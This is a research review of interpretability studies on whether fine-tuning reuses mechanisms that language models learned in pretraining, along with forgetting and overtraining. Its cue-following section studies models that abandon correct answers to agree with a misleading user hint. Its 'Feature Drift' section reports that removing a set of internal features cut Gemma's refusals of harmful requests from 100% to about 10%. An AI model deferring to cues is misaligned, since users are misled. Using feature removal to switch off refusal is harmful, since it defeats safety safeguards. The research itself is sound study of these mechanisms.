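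In Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues found a circuit of 72 heads that work in four steps. Five heads gather information about the clause that first mentions the queried box. Twenty heads at the box label in the question use this information to compute the correct object's position in the list. Seven heads carry that position to the end of the prompt, where the other forty use it to attend to the object and copy it into the answer. The model therefore finds the object mainly by its position in the list. When the researchers copied the position-carrying heads' activations from a prompt whose answer was the third object into a run on a second prompt, the model output the third object in the second prompt's list.

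They then ran this circuit alone and unaltered in the other three models. They also searched for a circuit in Goat and ran that one in all four models. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Whole model | Llama-7B's circuit alone (72 heads) | Goat-7B's circuit alone (175 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 | 77 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67 | 65 | 76 |
| Goat-7B | 82 | 73 | 81 |
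| FLoat-7B | 82 | 72 | 79 |

Llama-7B's circuit accounts for 97% of Vicuna's accuracy and 88 to 89% of that of the arithmetic models. Each group of heads also did the same job in every model. Copying the activations of the last group from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. This does not show where the improvement began, because the output of the last group includes any improvement made at earlier steps. Copying activations from the heads that carry the position also helped a good deal, so some of the improvement probably began before the last group.

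Of the 72 heads in the Llama-7B circuit, counted by the position at which they act, 54 also appear in Goat's circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 1,024 heads, would share about four. The evidence for reuse is therefore strong, and it is stronger than the overlap figures discussed earlier for other models because it includes tests of what the heads do.

The claim that fine-tuning added heads to the circuit is less secure. The search ranks heads but gives no cut-off, so Prakash and colleagues chose how many to keep, starting from 90 in Llama-7B and 200 in Goat before pruning. Goat's larger circuit also works in Llama-7B, where it scores 11 points more than the whole model. Many of the extra heads may therefore have been useful before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues speculate that other heads in Llama-7B work against the correct answer. If so, part of the gain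 from arithmetic training might come from weakening those heads, which would be another way to improve an old mechanism without changing it. Prakash and colleagues did not test this.

### Arithmetic, where the base model mostly fails

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object that studies like this one use tasks the base model already does well, or fine-tune on general data, so fine-tuning mainly strengthens what the model can already do. They say people usually fine-tune a model because it is bad at something. The objection only partly applies to entity tracking, since Llama-7B got a third of the questions wrong and the models fine-tuned on arithmetic gained 16 points.

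Wang and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, on adding and subtracting numbers within ranges of 100 to 500, multiplying and dividing, continuing number sequences, finding least common multiples and evaluating linear functions. Before fine-tuning, the model got between 9.9% and 46.9% of the answers right. At each of eleven checkpoints, from the untouched model to the end of training, they scored the model's edges with EAP-IG and kept the top 5% as the circuit. They then counted the nodes (or edges) that changed between consecutive checkpoints. Their change rate is the average of these counts, as a percentage of the nodes (or edges) in the first circuit.

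Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes. Most new nodes were in the middle and later layers, most changed edges were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed. The changes shrank from one checkpoint to the next as accuracy rose. Two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B, showed the same pattern on addition and subtraction. Wang and colleagues infer that fine-tuning builds a new circuit mainly by rewiring the connections among components already in use, and they contrast this with the findings of Prakash and colleagues.

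Several things weaken that inference. A node stays in a circuit as long as one of its edges does, so nodes are bound to look steadier than edges. The rate also adds up changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so an edge that drops out and returns counts twice even if the final circuit is unchanged. And as the earlier section on overlap explained, two searches can return quite different edges for the same model. Wang and colleagues measured how far the circuit's edges shift when they alter 10 to 90% of the prompts, which is close to the baseline needed here. But they used it to compare the pretrained and fine-tuned models with a randomly initialised one, not to estimate how much of the change between checkpoints is noise.

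It is also unclear what the initial circuit was doing. Faithfulness was measured by how closely the circuit reproduced the whole model's output, whether or not that output was correct. Circuits in the untuned Pythia scored above 70% even for sums where the model got nine in ten wrong, so the search found the components behind mostly wrong answers. If fine-tuning later changed the edges, it may have replaced a poor method of adding or built one where the model had none, and we can't tell which from the edge counts.

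To show that the edge changes matter, Wang and colleagues used them to improve the fine-tuning itself. Their CircuitLoRA compares the circuits before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run, picks the five layers whose edges changed most, and then fine-tunes the model again with a larger LoRA addition in those layers. The size of the addition is its rank, which was 32 in the chosen layers and 8 elsewhere. One control put the larger additions in five random layers. Another used rank 16 throughout, which trains somewhat more parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs for each fine-tuning method:

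| Task | Before fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | Random layers | CircuitLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add and subtract, up to 100 | 46.9 | 96.7 | 95.7 | 96.9 |
| Add and subtract, up to 300 | 18.3 | 78.4 | 77.5 | 82.7 |
| Add and subtract, up to 500 | 9.9 | 68.3 | 63.7 | 70.6 |
| Multiply and divide | 39.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 96.0 |
| Continue a sequence | 15.7 | 83.4 | 81.7 | 92.2 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
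| Linear function | 32.0 | 97.3 | 97.7 | 99.4 |

CircuitLoRA scored highest on every task in the table, though by under two points on four of them. Some of this advantage may be due to its learning rate, which was different in the chosen layers and higher on most tasks. The paper lists those rates only for CircuitLoRA. Given the random-layer control, the layers with many changed edges are probably good places to train. That is consistent with rewiring, but equally consistent with those layers holding an existing mechanism that needed strengthening.

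The method needs a model that has already been fine-tuned, so it doesn't predict anything in advance. Wang and colleagues tested a partial workaround on two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Pythia solved 0.9% of these. They merged the circuits for the two separate operations and used the merged circuit to choose the layers. Accuracy reached 65.5%, compared with 67.2% using the circuit for the two-step task itself, 62.3% with random layers and 64.7% with plain LoRA at rank 32. The merged circuit shared 470 of its 1,000 highest-scoring edges with the two-step circuit. The addition and multiplication circuits shared 357, so a good part of that overlap is common to arithmetic prompts in general.

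### Following a misleading cue

A base model can also have a mechanism that its low score doesn't reveal. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions with a cue, text that points to a wrong option without giving evidence for it, such as "I think the answer is B." A model caves when it answers correctly without the cue but switches to the cued option with it. The other main cues were a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and an example showing the same question with a wrong label.

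In several instruction-tuned models, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time, at the position where the answer begins, with its output on the prompt without the cue. They then ranked the heads by how many of the answers switched by the cue changed back. Replacing the top eight heads together reversed 92% of the switches in Llama-3.1-8B, 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, pooled over the four cues, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. Most of the test cases were new, but 20% of those for Llama had also been used to select the heads. In the two models tested this way, heads selected without one type of cue still reversed 60 to 98% of the switches that cue caused. The effect was spread over more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where replacing eight reversed only 44% of the switches.

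If alignment training had taught the models to defer to users, their base models should cave less. Whether they do depends on the format of the prompt. Tuned models normally read a chat format, with markers for the turns of user and assistant, which most base models handle badly. Gupta and colleagues compared each base model with its tuned version on questions that both got right without the cue, in chat format and then in plain text. The table gives the percentage of those questions on which each model caved:

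| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9 | 62.4 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5 | 25.1 | 2.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 47.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 50.8 | 19.3 | 45.9 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 24.8 | 7.8 | 20.5 | 14.8 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 33.1 | 43.0 | 19.4 | 77.4 |

In chat format, three of the base models seem to cave rarely or never, but they also rarely answer correctly there, so they have few correct answers to abandon. In plain text all six cave, and tuning made four of them cave significantly less. The difference in Gemma-2-2B is not significant. Tuning made OLMo cave significantly more, but the increase is not significant when the researchers score generated text instead of the probabilities of the option letters.

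Gupta and colleagues tested whether tuning had rewritten the heads by copying two of each head's weight matrices, the query and output weights, from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, into Tulu-3-8B, a tuned version with public checkpoints from each training stage. They did this for three heads that attend mostly to the cued letter and three that have a large effect on the answer. Tulu picked the cued option on 81 to 82% of prompts after the copying, compared with 80% before. Copying weights can change this behaviour, since copying the first twelve layers of the tuned model into the base raised the base model's rate from 21% to 90%. The difference between the models therefore seems to come from the input the heads receive rather than from their query and output weights. But the test covers only the part of the mechanism inside the heads, because a copied head still receives its input from the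 rest of the tuned model.

Very little training brought out the behaviour in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama-3.1-8B base model for 50 steps on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. It then chose the cued option on 86 to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for the model trained on the full set of 939,000 examples. Even fine-tuning on 200 examples of code raised the rate to 81 to 91%. Intervening on the eight heads found in Meta's own tuned model reversed 54 to 73% of the new model's switches, while intervening on random heads reversed at most 3%. Without a cue, however, the tuned copies answered only 48 to 54% of the questions correctly, against 73% for the model trained on the full set.

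Placing eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question had part of the same effect without any training, taking the base model from 22% to 69%. In a separate test, the dialogue caused caving on 46% of 41 prompts, and the same words without the chat roles caused none, but the researchers had not planned that comparison and the prompts came from only 11 different questions. Still, training on 200 generic examples is very unlikely to have taught the model how to defer to users. The simplest explanation is that it made an existing mechanism available in a new format.

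Later training changed how strongly the cue acts. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 both go through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a cue raises the probability of the cued option before and after the reinforcement learning. This effect grew in 12 of 13 tests, by 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points, and 11 of the increases were significant after correction for multiple tests. The exception was the 70-billion-parameter Tulu, whose weights changed one forty-fifth as much during reinforcement learning as those of the 8-billion one. Meta's tuned model starts from the same base as Tulu but ended about 15 points less susceptible to the cue, so the training recipe matters even when the starting mechanism is the same.

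They traced the increase to six middle layers by running one checkpoint with the attention patterns that the other produced on the same prompt. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, this moved the cue's effect 61 to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, increasing the same layers' attention to the cue increased its effect at every step, from 0.05 with no attention to 0.23 at four times the natural level. The layers that reinforcement learning changed therefore already contributed to the cue's effect in the base model.

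Gupta and colleagues list thirteen criteria that they set in advance and did not meet, and they recorded them in a project log with no outside timestamps. One criterion required the six layers to move the effect more than twice as much as any control set, but in Tulu some random sets moved it about as much as the six layers did. Those sets included layer 17, which contains an important head of the circuit. New random sets without that layer moved less than 30% of the effect in all 80 cases, but the researchers tested them on the same questions where they had found the problem. They had also required that matching the attention to the cue between the two checkpoints move at least 60% of the difference in all four cases, and in one case it moved only 51%.

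The evidence outside multiple choice is weak. On open trivia questions, the circuit's heads reversed 15.6% of Gemma-2-2B's switches, compared with 1.3 to 7.1% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B they reversed only 4 of 56, one more than the best random set. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their heads may overlap with those that pick the letter in any multiple-choice question. If so, the pretrained mechanism might be one that chooses among options in general and can be influenced by a cue.

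### Old representations with new uses

Some behaviours seem to be absent from the base model in every format. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied backtracking, in which a model drops a line of reasoning and tries another, often after a word such as "Wait". They collected 300 traces from a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made from Llama-3.1-8B, and had GPT-4o mark the places where the model backtracked.

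Then they ran the base model on the same traces, averaged its layer-10 activations from about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, and subtracted the average over all the traces to get a direction. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations as it wrote made it backtrack more, about as reliably as a direction taken from the reasoning model itself. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, and neither made the base model backtrack. So the base model already represented something that precedes backtracking, and fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to backtrack in response to it.

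The direction may represent something quite general in the base model. The model was reading text in which a reasoner was about to change course, and a good text predictor should pick up signs of that. The direction was also active in many other places, including some where no backtracking followed, and backtracking sometimes occurred without it. Random noise also raised the rate of "Wait" somewhat, though much less than the direction did. Ward and colleagues examined a single reasoning model. They present the result as proof that such representations exist in base models and do not explain the rest of the mechanism.

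In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) make the broader claim that instruction tuning mostly changes when existing features become active. They trained sparse autoencoders on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and applied them to the chat versions. The share of activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct rose by 7 to 8%, and about 5% of that came from switching to chat text while still using the base model. On the 13 to 17% of tokens where base and chat activations differed most, the autoencoders still reconstructed the chat activations well, but only 10 to 50% of the active features were common to both models. This agrees with Chopra, who also found that features shifted far more than raw activations. However, the low overlap is partly a result of choosing the most divergent tokens.

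Their causal test concerned refusal in Gemma-2-2B, where a single direction in the chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. They picked the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and the 64 that responded most in the base model. The two sets shared only five features. A combination of the chat features had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, and a combination of the base features had 0.34. Removing the chat combination from the model's activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing the base combination cut it to about 70%. Adding the chat combination made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests, while adding the base combination made it refuse under 5%.

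A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features capture only about a quarter of the direction, measured by squared length. The full autoencoder may capture more. In a separate check on Gemma, *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that autoencoders trained on base models reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, compared with 0.98 after further training on chat data. So the base model's features can express most of the refusal direction. But a dictionary with 65,536 entries can express many directions. The comparison of the two sets of 64 also mixes the effect of tuning with that of the prompt format, since the chat model was given its own template and the base model was given plain text. The study shows that new behaviour can use old features, but not how the chat model learned to activate them on harmful requests.

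### What a matched comparison would need

Prior competence could explain the disagreement between Prakash and Wang, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell. Llama-7B started at 66% and Pythia at 10 to 47%. Prakash and colleagues studied a skill that the fine-tuning data never exercised, whereas Wang and colleagues studied the skill they were training. A mechanism may survive, whatever its initial strength, because nothing in the data favored changing it. Goat and FLoat would allow a direct test, since they learned arithmetic, but Prakash and colleagues did not examine how these models do arithmetic.

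The studies also measured different things. Prakash and colleagues compared attention heads and their roles, but left MLP blocks out of the search and did not count edges. Wang and colleagues counted nodes and edges, including MLP blocks, but did not test the role of any component. The studies partly agree on nodes, because Wang and colleagues also found high node similarity before and after fine-tuning. The conflict is over edges, which only Wang and colleagues measured. Model size and the form of the update seem to be weaker explanations. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in OPT-6.7B, nearly as large as Llama-7B, and each study got similar results with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

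Wang and colleagues' addition tasks come closest to a fair test of competence, because the operation and the model stay the same while starting accuracy falls from 46.9% with numbers up to 100 to 9.9% with numbers up to 500. If weak competence causes rewiring, the edges should change more as the numbers grow. Wang and colleagues plot the change rates for these tasks but do not relate them to starting accuracy. The plots would not settle the question, because they trained the easiest version for two passes through the data and the others for four.

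A matched comparison would take one model and one skill and vary only the starting competence, for example by fine-tuning copies saved at different points in pretraining. Researchers would have to measure that competence in more than one prompt format, with and without worked examples, because a base model that fails in chat format may still succeed in plain text. They would also need to search for circuits of a fixed size, repeat the search on fresh prompts in the original model to see how much edges vary without fine-tuning, and run each circuit in the other model, as Prakash and colleagues did. Testing an unrelated skill in the same models would show whether fine-tuning affects only the skill it trains.

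A model that starts at 10% accuracy has more to learn than one that starts at 66%, so its weights will probably move further, and that alone could change more edges. Researchers could control for this by comparing the copies after equal gains in accuracy and again after equal movement of the weights. If the weaker copies still lost more of the old circuit in both comparisons, the difference in prior competence would be the likely cause.

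## Model size and length of pretraining

Copies of one model saved at different points in pretraining differ in both competence, which is how well the model does a particular task before fine-tuning, and amount of pretraining, which is the number of tokens it has trained on. The amount of pretraining may itself affect fine-tuning. Comparing small models with large ones adds a third difference, parameter count, which is the number of weights in a model. Researchers often divide the number of training tokens by the parameter count, because a trillion tokens is a lot for a small model and not much for a large one.

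Larger models may reuse pretrained mechanisms more during fine-tuning. They have room for more mechanisms, so they are more likely to have one that suits the new task, and their lower intrinsic dimension lets fine-tuning work by adjusting fewer free parameters. Alternatively, larger models may reuse more only because they are better at most tasks before fine-tuning, in which case a small model with the same competence would reuse just as much.

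The effects of model size and pretraining length are hard to separate. For a given architecture, dataset and training recipe, the parameter count and the token count largely determine how well a model predicts text. If researchers train small and large models on the same tokens, the large ones will be more competent. If they instead match the models on loss (the average prediction error), the small ones will have trained on more tokens per parameter.

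### Forgetting in image networks

Most of the evidence on size concerns forgetting, a fall in performance on an old task after training on a new one. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained three vision transformers with 5.7 to 86.7 million parameters and five ResNets, an older kind of image network, with 14 to 62.6 million. They used about 14 million labelled photographs from ImageNet21k. They then fine-tuned each network on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, and then on the other five. While learning the second set, the smallest transformer lost about 6.5% of accuracy on the first set, and the largest lost less than half a percent.

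The largest transformer was also much better prepared for the first set. A linear classifier on its frozen pretrained activations reached 94.9% accuracy, compared with 76.8% for the smallest transformer, so model size is confounded with competence before fine-tuning.

Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether better performance on the first set explained the result. They stopped fine-tuning each pretrained ResNet early, so that it did no better on that set than a ResNet of the same size trained from scratch. The pretrained networks still forgot less, so higher accuracy on the first set doesn't fully explain the benefit of pretraining. Among the networks trained from scratch, size made no clear difference. But this control compares networks of equal size, so it doesn't show that a large pretrained network forgets less than a small one that performs equally well on the first set.

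A dataset of photographed house numbers provides a harder test. Linear classifiers on frozen features from the two networks tested reached only 31 to 38% accuracy, yet the average error on the two halves of the task still fell as network size increased. This suggests that prior competence is not the whole explanation, although average error would also fall if larger networks learned both halves better.

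These tests measured whether a network kept something it had learned in fine-tuning. The skill from pretraining fared worse. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet21k, in percent:

| Network | Parameters | After pretraining | After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 | After fine-tuning on house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest transformer | 5.7M | 27.2 | 18.6 | 0.9 |
| Middle transformer | 19.6M | 37.0 | 32.2 | 7.8 |
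| Largest transformer | 86.7M | 47.7 | 43.0 | 30.2 |
| Smallest ResNet | 14.0M | 37.9 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Largest ResNet | 62.6M | 44.6 | 20.8 | 0.3 |

The largest transformer kept 63% of its original accuracy after fine-tuning on the house numbers, and the smallest kept 3%. Every ResNet lost nearly all of its original accuracy.

### Forgetting in language models

Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models of 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, fine-tuning them on film reviews and then, for longer, on Wikipedia. The best joint performance on the two datasets improved with model size, but it did not follow the steep power law they had found in image networks.

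Later studies of language models disagree about whether larger models forget less. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that small models lost up to 80% of the progress made in pretraining when fine-tuned on scientific papers, and that larger models kept more. *RL's Razor* (2025) found no advantage for larger models. In its experiments, fine-tuning instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters to high accuracy on science questions substantially reduced the general abilities of all three, although the larger models started with better ones.

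Even the summaries of earlier work conflict. *RL's Razor* cites Luo and colleagues for the claim that forgetting decreases as models get larger, while *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists what appears to be the same study as finding that forgetting increases.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, came closest to separating the three quantities. They pretrained small transformers on English web text and fine-tuned them on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss, so every model that succeeded had learned the new task equally well. Among models with 6 million parameters, those pretrained for longer forgot more English. When they instead compared models of different sizes, each pretrained to the same English loss, the larger models forgot less.

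The second result contradicts the simplest form of the rival explanation, since the models began equally competent at English. But it doesn't isolate parameter count, because the smaller models needed more tokens per parameter to reach the same loss. Marek and colleagues attribute both results to spare capacity. In their account, a transformer can store only a few bits per parameter, so a small model with very long pretraining is nearly full and must overwrite something to learn Spanish. They also found that penalising changes in the model's predictions on old text reduced forgetting much more than extra size did.

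Spare capacity alone may not be enough to reduce forgetting. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) identifies feature learning, the extent to which training changes a network's internal features, as a key factor in whether scale reduces forgetting. It also cites earlier work in which longer training cancelled the benefit of scale.

### Preserved mechanisms and reused ones

Low forgetting shows that an old skill still works, but the new skill may not be built on it. A model with spare capacity could learn Spanish in parts of the network that English hardly uses, leaving the English mechanism intact without reusing it. If that happens, larger models will forget less while also reusing less.

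Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, found something similar in small image networks. They first trained the networks on real images with random labels, then mostly on the correct task, and compared the hidden units most active on each. These two sets of units generally overlapped less in wider networks, although the overlap rose again in the largest networks under the strictest definition of "most active". The useless first phase also hampered the wider networks less.

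Pretraining on random labels leaves almost nothing worth reusing, so avoiding the old units was the right response. A useful first task might have given the opposite result. Harwani and Zheng pretrained language models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish before English, and all ended with a higher English loss than models trained on English from the start. But they measured only loss in those models, which doesn't show whether old units were reused, and they gave larger models more data, so the effect of size can't be separated from the effect of data.

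Ramasesh and colleagues' own explanation also fits separation better than reuse. They measured how much the activations for different image classes overlap, where values near zero mean the classes use nearly separate directions. The average overlap was 0.907 for a ResNet trained from scratch and 0.466 for the same architecture after pretraining, and it fell further as pretrained networks got larger.

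### Circuits that keep their algorithm

Learning whether size affects mechanisms directly requires looking inside the models. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) used EAP-IG to find circuits in Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints spread over 300 billion tokens of pretraining. The four tasks were simple, such as making a verb agree with its subject, or completing "John gave a drink to" with the name of the other person mentioned earlier in the sentence.

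Individual heads changed function, though accuracy hardly changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying the right name after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which supplied the next item in a sequence, lost that function late in training just as a third head took it up.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm for the name task changed when the heads did. In the circuit they found, some heads detect the repeated name, others use this to steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name and suppresses the repeated one. For each of these steps, they measured the share of the total effect that came from the heads expected to perform it. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last group, and stayed stable through training in models with at least 160 million parameters. The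 smallest of these models lacked one type of head that the others used to detect repetition, but its algorithm was otherwise much the same.

The result does not fit neatly into the categories of reuse and replacement, because the computation persists while the components that carry it out change. A count of shared heads would overstate replacement. These changes occurred during ordinary pretraining, with no new task to cause them, so some turnover after fine-tuning may be the normal drift of a model that is still learning.

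Tigges and colleagues did not study fine-tuning, and their finding may not apply to it. Throughout pretraining, the model keeps seeing text in which it has to pick the right name, so the loss rewards any head that takes over from a failing one. Fine-tuning on arithmetic, for example, provides no such reward. The algorithm analysis also covers only one easy task in one family of models, and they expect that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, might behave differently.

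Choosing easy tasks made it possible to compare models of different sizes at similar competence. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, and all except the 70-million-parameter one ended at about the same performance on each task. The set of components in the circuit changed less over training in the larger models. This is the best evidence that size itself stabilises a mechanism, though it covers only pretraining.

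A literature search found no study that compares circuits before and after fine-tuning across several sizes of one model family. The closest is Wang and colleagues' comparison of Pythia-1.4B, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Fine-tuning changed more of the nodes and edges in the larger models, and the most in OPT-6.7B. The reuse hypothesis predicts the opposite, but the models come from three families with different architectures, and any of those differences could be responsible.

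The missing study would also have to correct for circuit size. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models have circuits with more nodes, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Yet *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits contained about 30% of all edges in Pythia-70M and about 3% in Pythia-1.4B. Two random circuits in the smaller model would therefore share about ten times as large a fraction of their edges as two in the larger model. Using a fixed circuit size could also mislead, because cue-following was spread over more heads in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model than in its smaller relative.

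### Longer pretraining and more fragile weights

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions, choosing the learning rate that worked best on that task for each checkpoint. The base model improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction-following, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

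Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. They did not find it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo at up to 3 trillion tokens, but that may be because the larger model was trained on fewer tokens per parameter, about 430 compared with 3,000 for the smaller model. If this ratio is what matters, the larger model would reach the same point only after about 21 trillion tokens, far more than they tested.

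Springer and colleagues' proposed explanation is that weights grow more sensitive to change as pretraining continues. They pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. Both the noise and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate damaged predictions on ordinary web text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Even when they tuned the learning rate for each model, long pretraining eventually worsened web-text prediction after fine-tuning on four of six datasets, and performance on the new task on two.

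In a two-layer linear network, they could derive the effect. Such a network learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. If $\sigma_n$ is the strength of the $n$-th feature, $d$ the width of the network and $\gamma$ the size of the noise, then learning that feature changes the loss after noise, $\widetilde{L}$, by

$$\widetilde{L}(t_n) - \widetilde{L}(t_{n-1}) \ge \left(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n\right)\sigma_n .$$

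Learning the feature lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but the noise then damages that feature, which raises the loss by $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$. Later features are weaker, so $\sigma_n$ eventually falls below $2d\gamma^2$, and from then on further pretraining makes the perturbed network worse. The less trained network is more robust because noise can't damage a feature the network never learned. Real fine-tuning moves weights in particular directions, not at random, so the derivation shows how such a trade-off can arise but does not establish that it caused the losses in OLMo.

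The number of tokens may not be the cause either. Springer and colleagues note that the OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints had also trained at lower rates. They removed this difference in their small models by lowering the rate to zero in every run, and sensitivity still grew with the token count. However, the longer runs still spent more steps at low rates.

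Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute catastrophic overtraining to the falling learning rate. They studied sharpness, which is how steeply the loss rises when the weights change. They estimated it much as Springer and colleagues did, by adding noise and measuring how far the predictions shifted. Two of their models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, had pretrained at a constant learning rate for a long time before the rate dropped. Sharpness stayed flat until the drop and then rose steeply.

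When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints from before and after the learning rate drop, forgetting rose sharply at the drop. The angle between the base model's internal representations and the fine-tuned model's also rose sharply there, after staying constant through all the earlier pretraining. This is correlational evidence from one model, as they acknowledge, but it suggests that a long pretraining run need not make a model's representations easier to disturb until the learning rate falls.

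*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) intervened on sharpness directly by pretraining small OLMo models with either a standard optimiser or one that seeks weights where small changes do little harm. When both models had 60 million parameters and 192 billion tokens of pretraining, the one trained with the second optimiser forgot less on all five fine-tuning datasets, compared at equal performance on the new task. Across the sizes and token budgets tested, the second optimiser gave similar or worse pretraining loss, so its advantage did not come from model size, more pretraining or greater competence.

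## How closely the new task is related to what the model already does

Unlike model size and the length of pretraining, relatedness depends on both the model and the task, so the same model can be close to one new task and far from another. People usually judge relatedness by comparing the tasks. Two tasks have similar inputs if they use the same kind of text, and similar outputs if they ask for the same kind of answer, such as a label or a number. They share a computation if the model solves both with the same internal steps. Shared computation matters most for reuse, but it can't be determined from the data alone. It is a looser condition than what Jain and colleagues call strong relevance, since two tasks can have some steps in common even if a light transformation of the model's solution to one wouldn't solve the other.

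A new task can be close to a familiar one in computation but not in wording. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" with ordinary base-10 addition, using the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. The calendar question is therefore close to 8 + 6 in computation. Language models represent months as points on a circle, and Llama converts the total back to that form in its late layers. A model could also get the right month by moving round the circle, so the question alone doesn't determine which tasks it is related to.

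### Addition, subtraction and multiplication on a clock

The clearest example of the opposite case, where tasks look alike but need different computations, is arithmetic with numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained small networks to add modulo 31, so that 20 + 15 gives 4. Each network had two hidden layers of 256 neurons and learned from 60% of the possible pairs of numbers. It first memorised the training pairs and later answered the held-out pairs correctly, a delayed generalisation known as grokking. Sager and colleagues then fine-tuned the whole network on another operation and counted the epochs (passes through the training data) until accuracy on new pairs reached 90%.

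On the surface, subtraction and multiplication are about equally close to addition. All three tasks have the same inputs and possible answers. Of the 961 pairs of numbers, subtraction gives the same answer as addition on 31, and multiplication does on 30.

The difference lies in how the network adds. It represents a number $a$ as the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a/31$ on a circle, where the whole number $k$ is called a frequency, and it uses a few frequencies together so that the correct answer stands out from its neighbours. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles:

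$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b .$$

For subtraction, the minus sign on the right becomes a plus, and the sines and cosines stay the same. Multiplication has no such formula in these angles. Writing each number except 0 as a power of 3 modulo 31 turns multiplication into addition of the exponents, but it puts the numbers in a different order around the circle. For example, 2 and 3 are neighbours for addition, but their exponents are 24 and 1.

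A network pretrained on addition learned subtraction in 640 epochs on average, compared with 1,410 for a network trained from scratch. But networks pretrained on addition needed at least 50% more epochs to learn multiplication than a network trained from scratch. They took 1,800 to 2,020 epochs, depending on how they had been pretrained, compared with 1,200 from scratch.

About 85 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer had outgoing weights so small that they hardly affected the output. Sager and colleagues call these nearly unused. In a follow-up with five networks per condition, they deleted them, which left accuracy on addition at 99.6%, and fine-tuned again. They also fine-tuned networks trained with a modified rule that gives every neuron a learning signal of the same size. These spread-out networks add with the same Fourier method, but use nearly all their neurons. The table gives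 the average number of epochs to 90% accuracy:

| New task (modulo 31) | Ordinary addition network | Same, nearly unused neurons deleted | Spread-out addition network | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a - b$ | 652 | 1,204 | 1,480 | 1,300 |
| $b - a$ | 528 | 1,020 | 1,440 | 1,304 |
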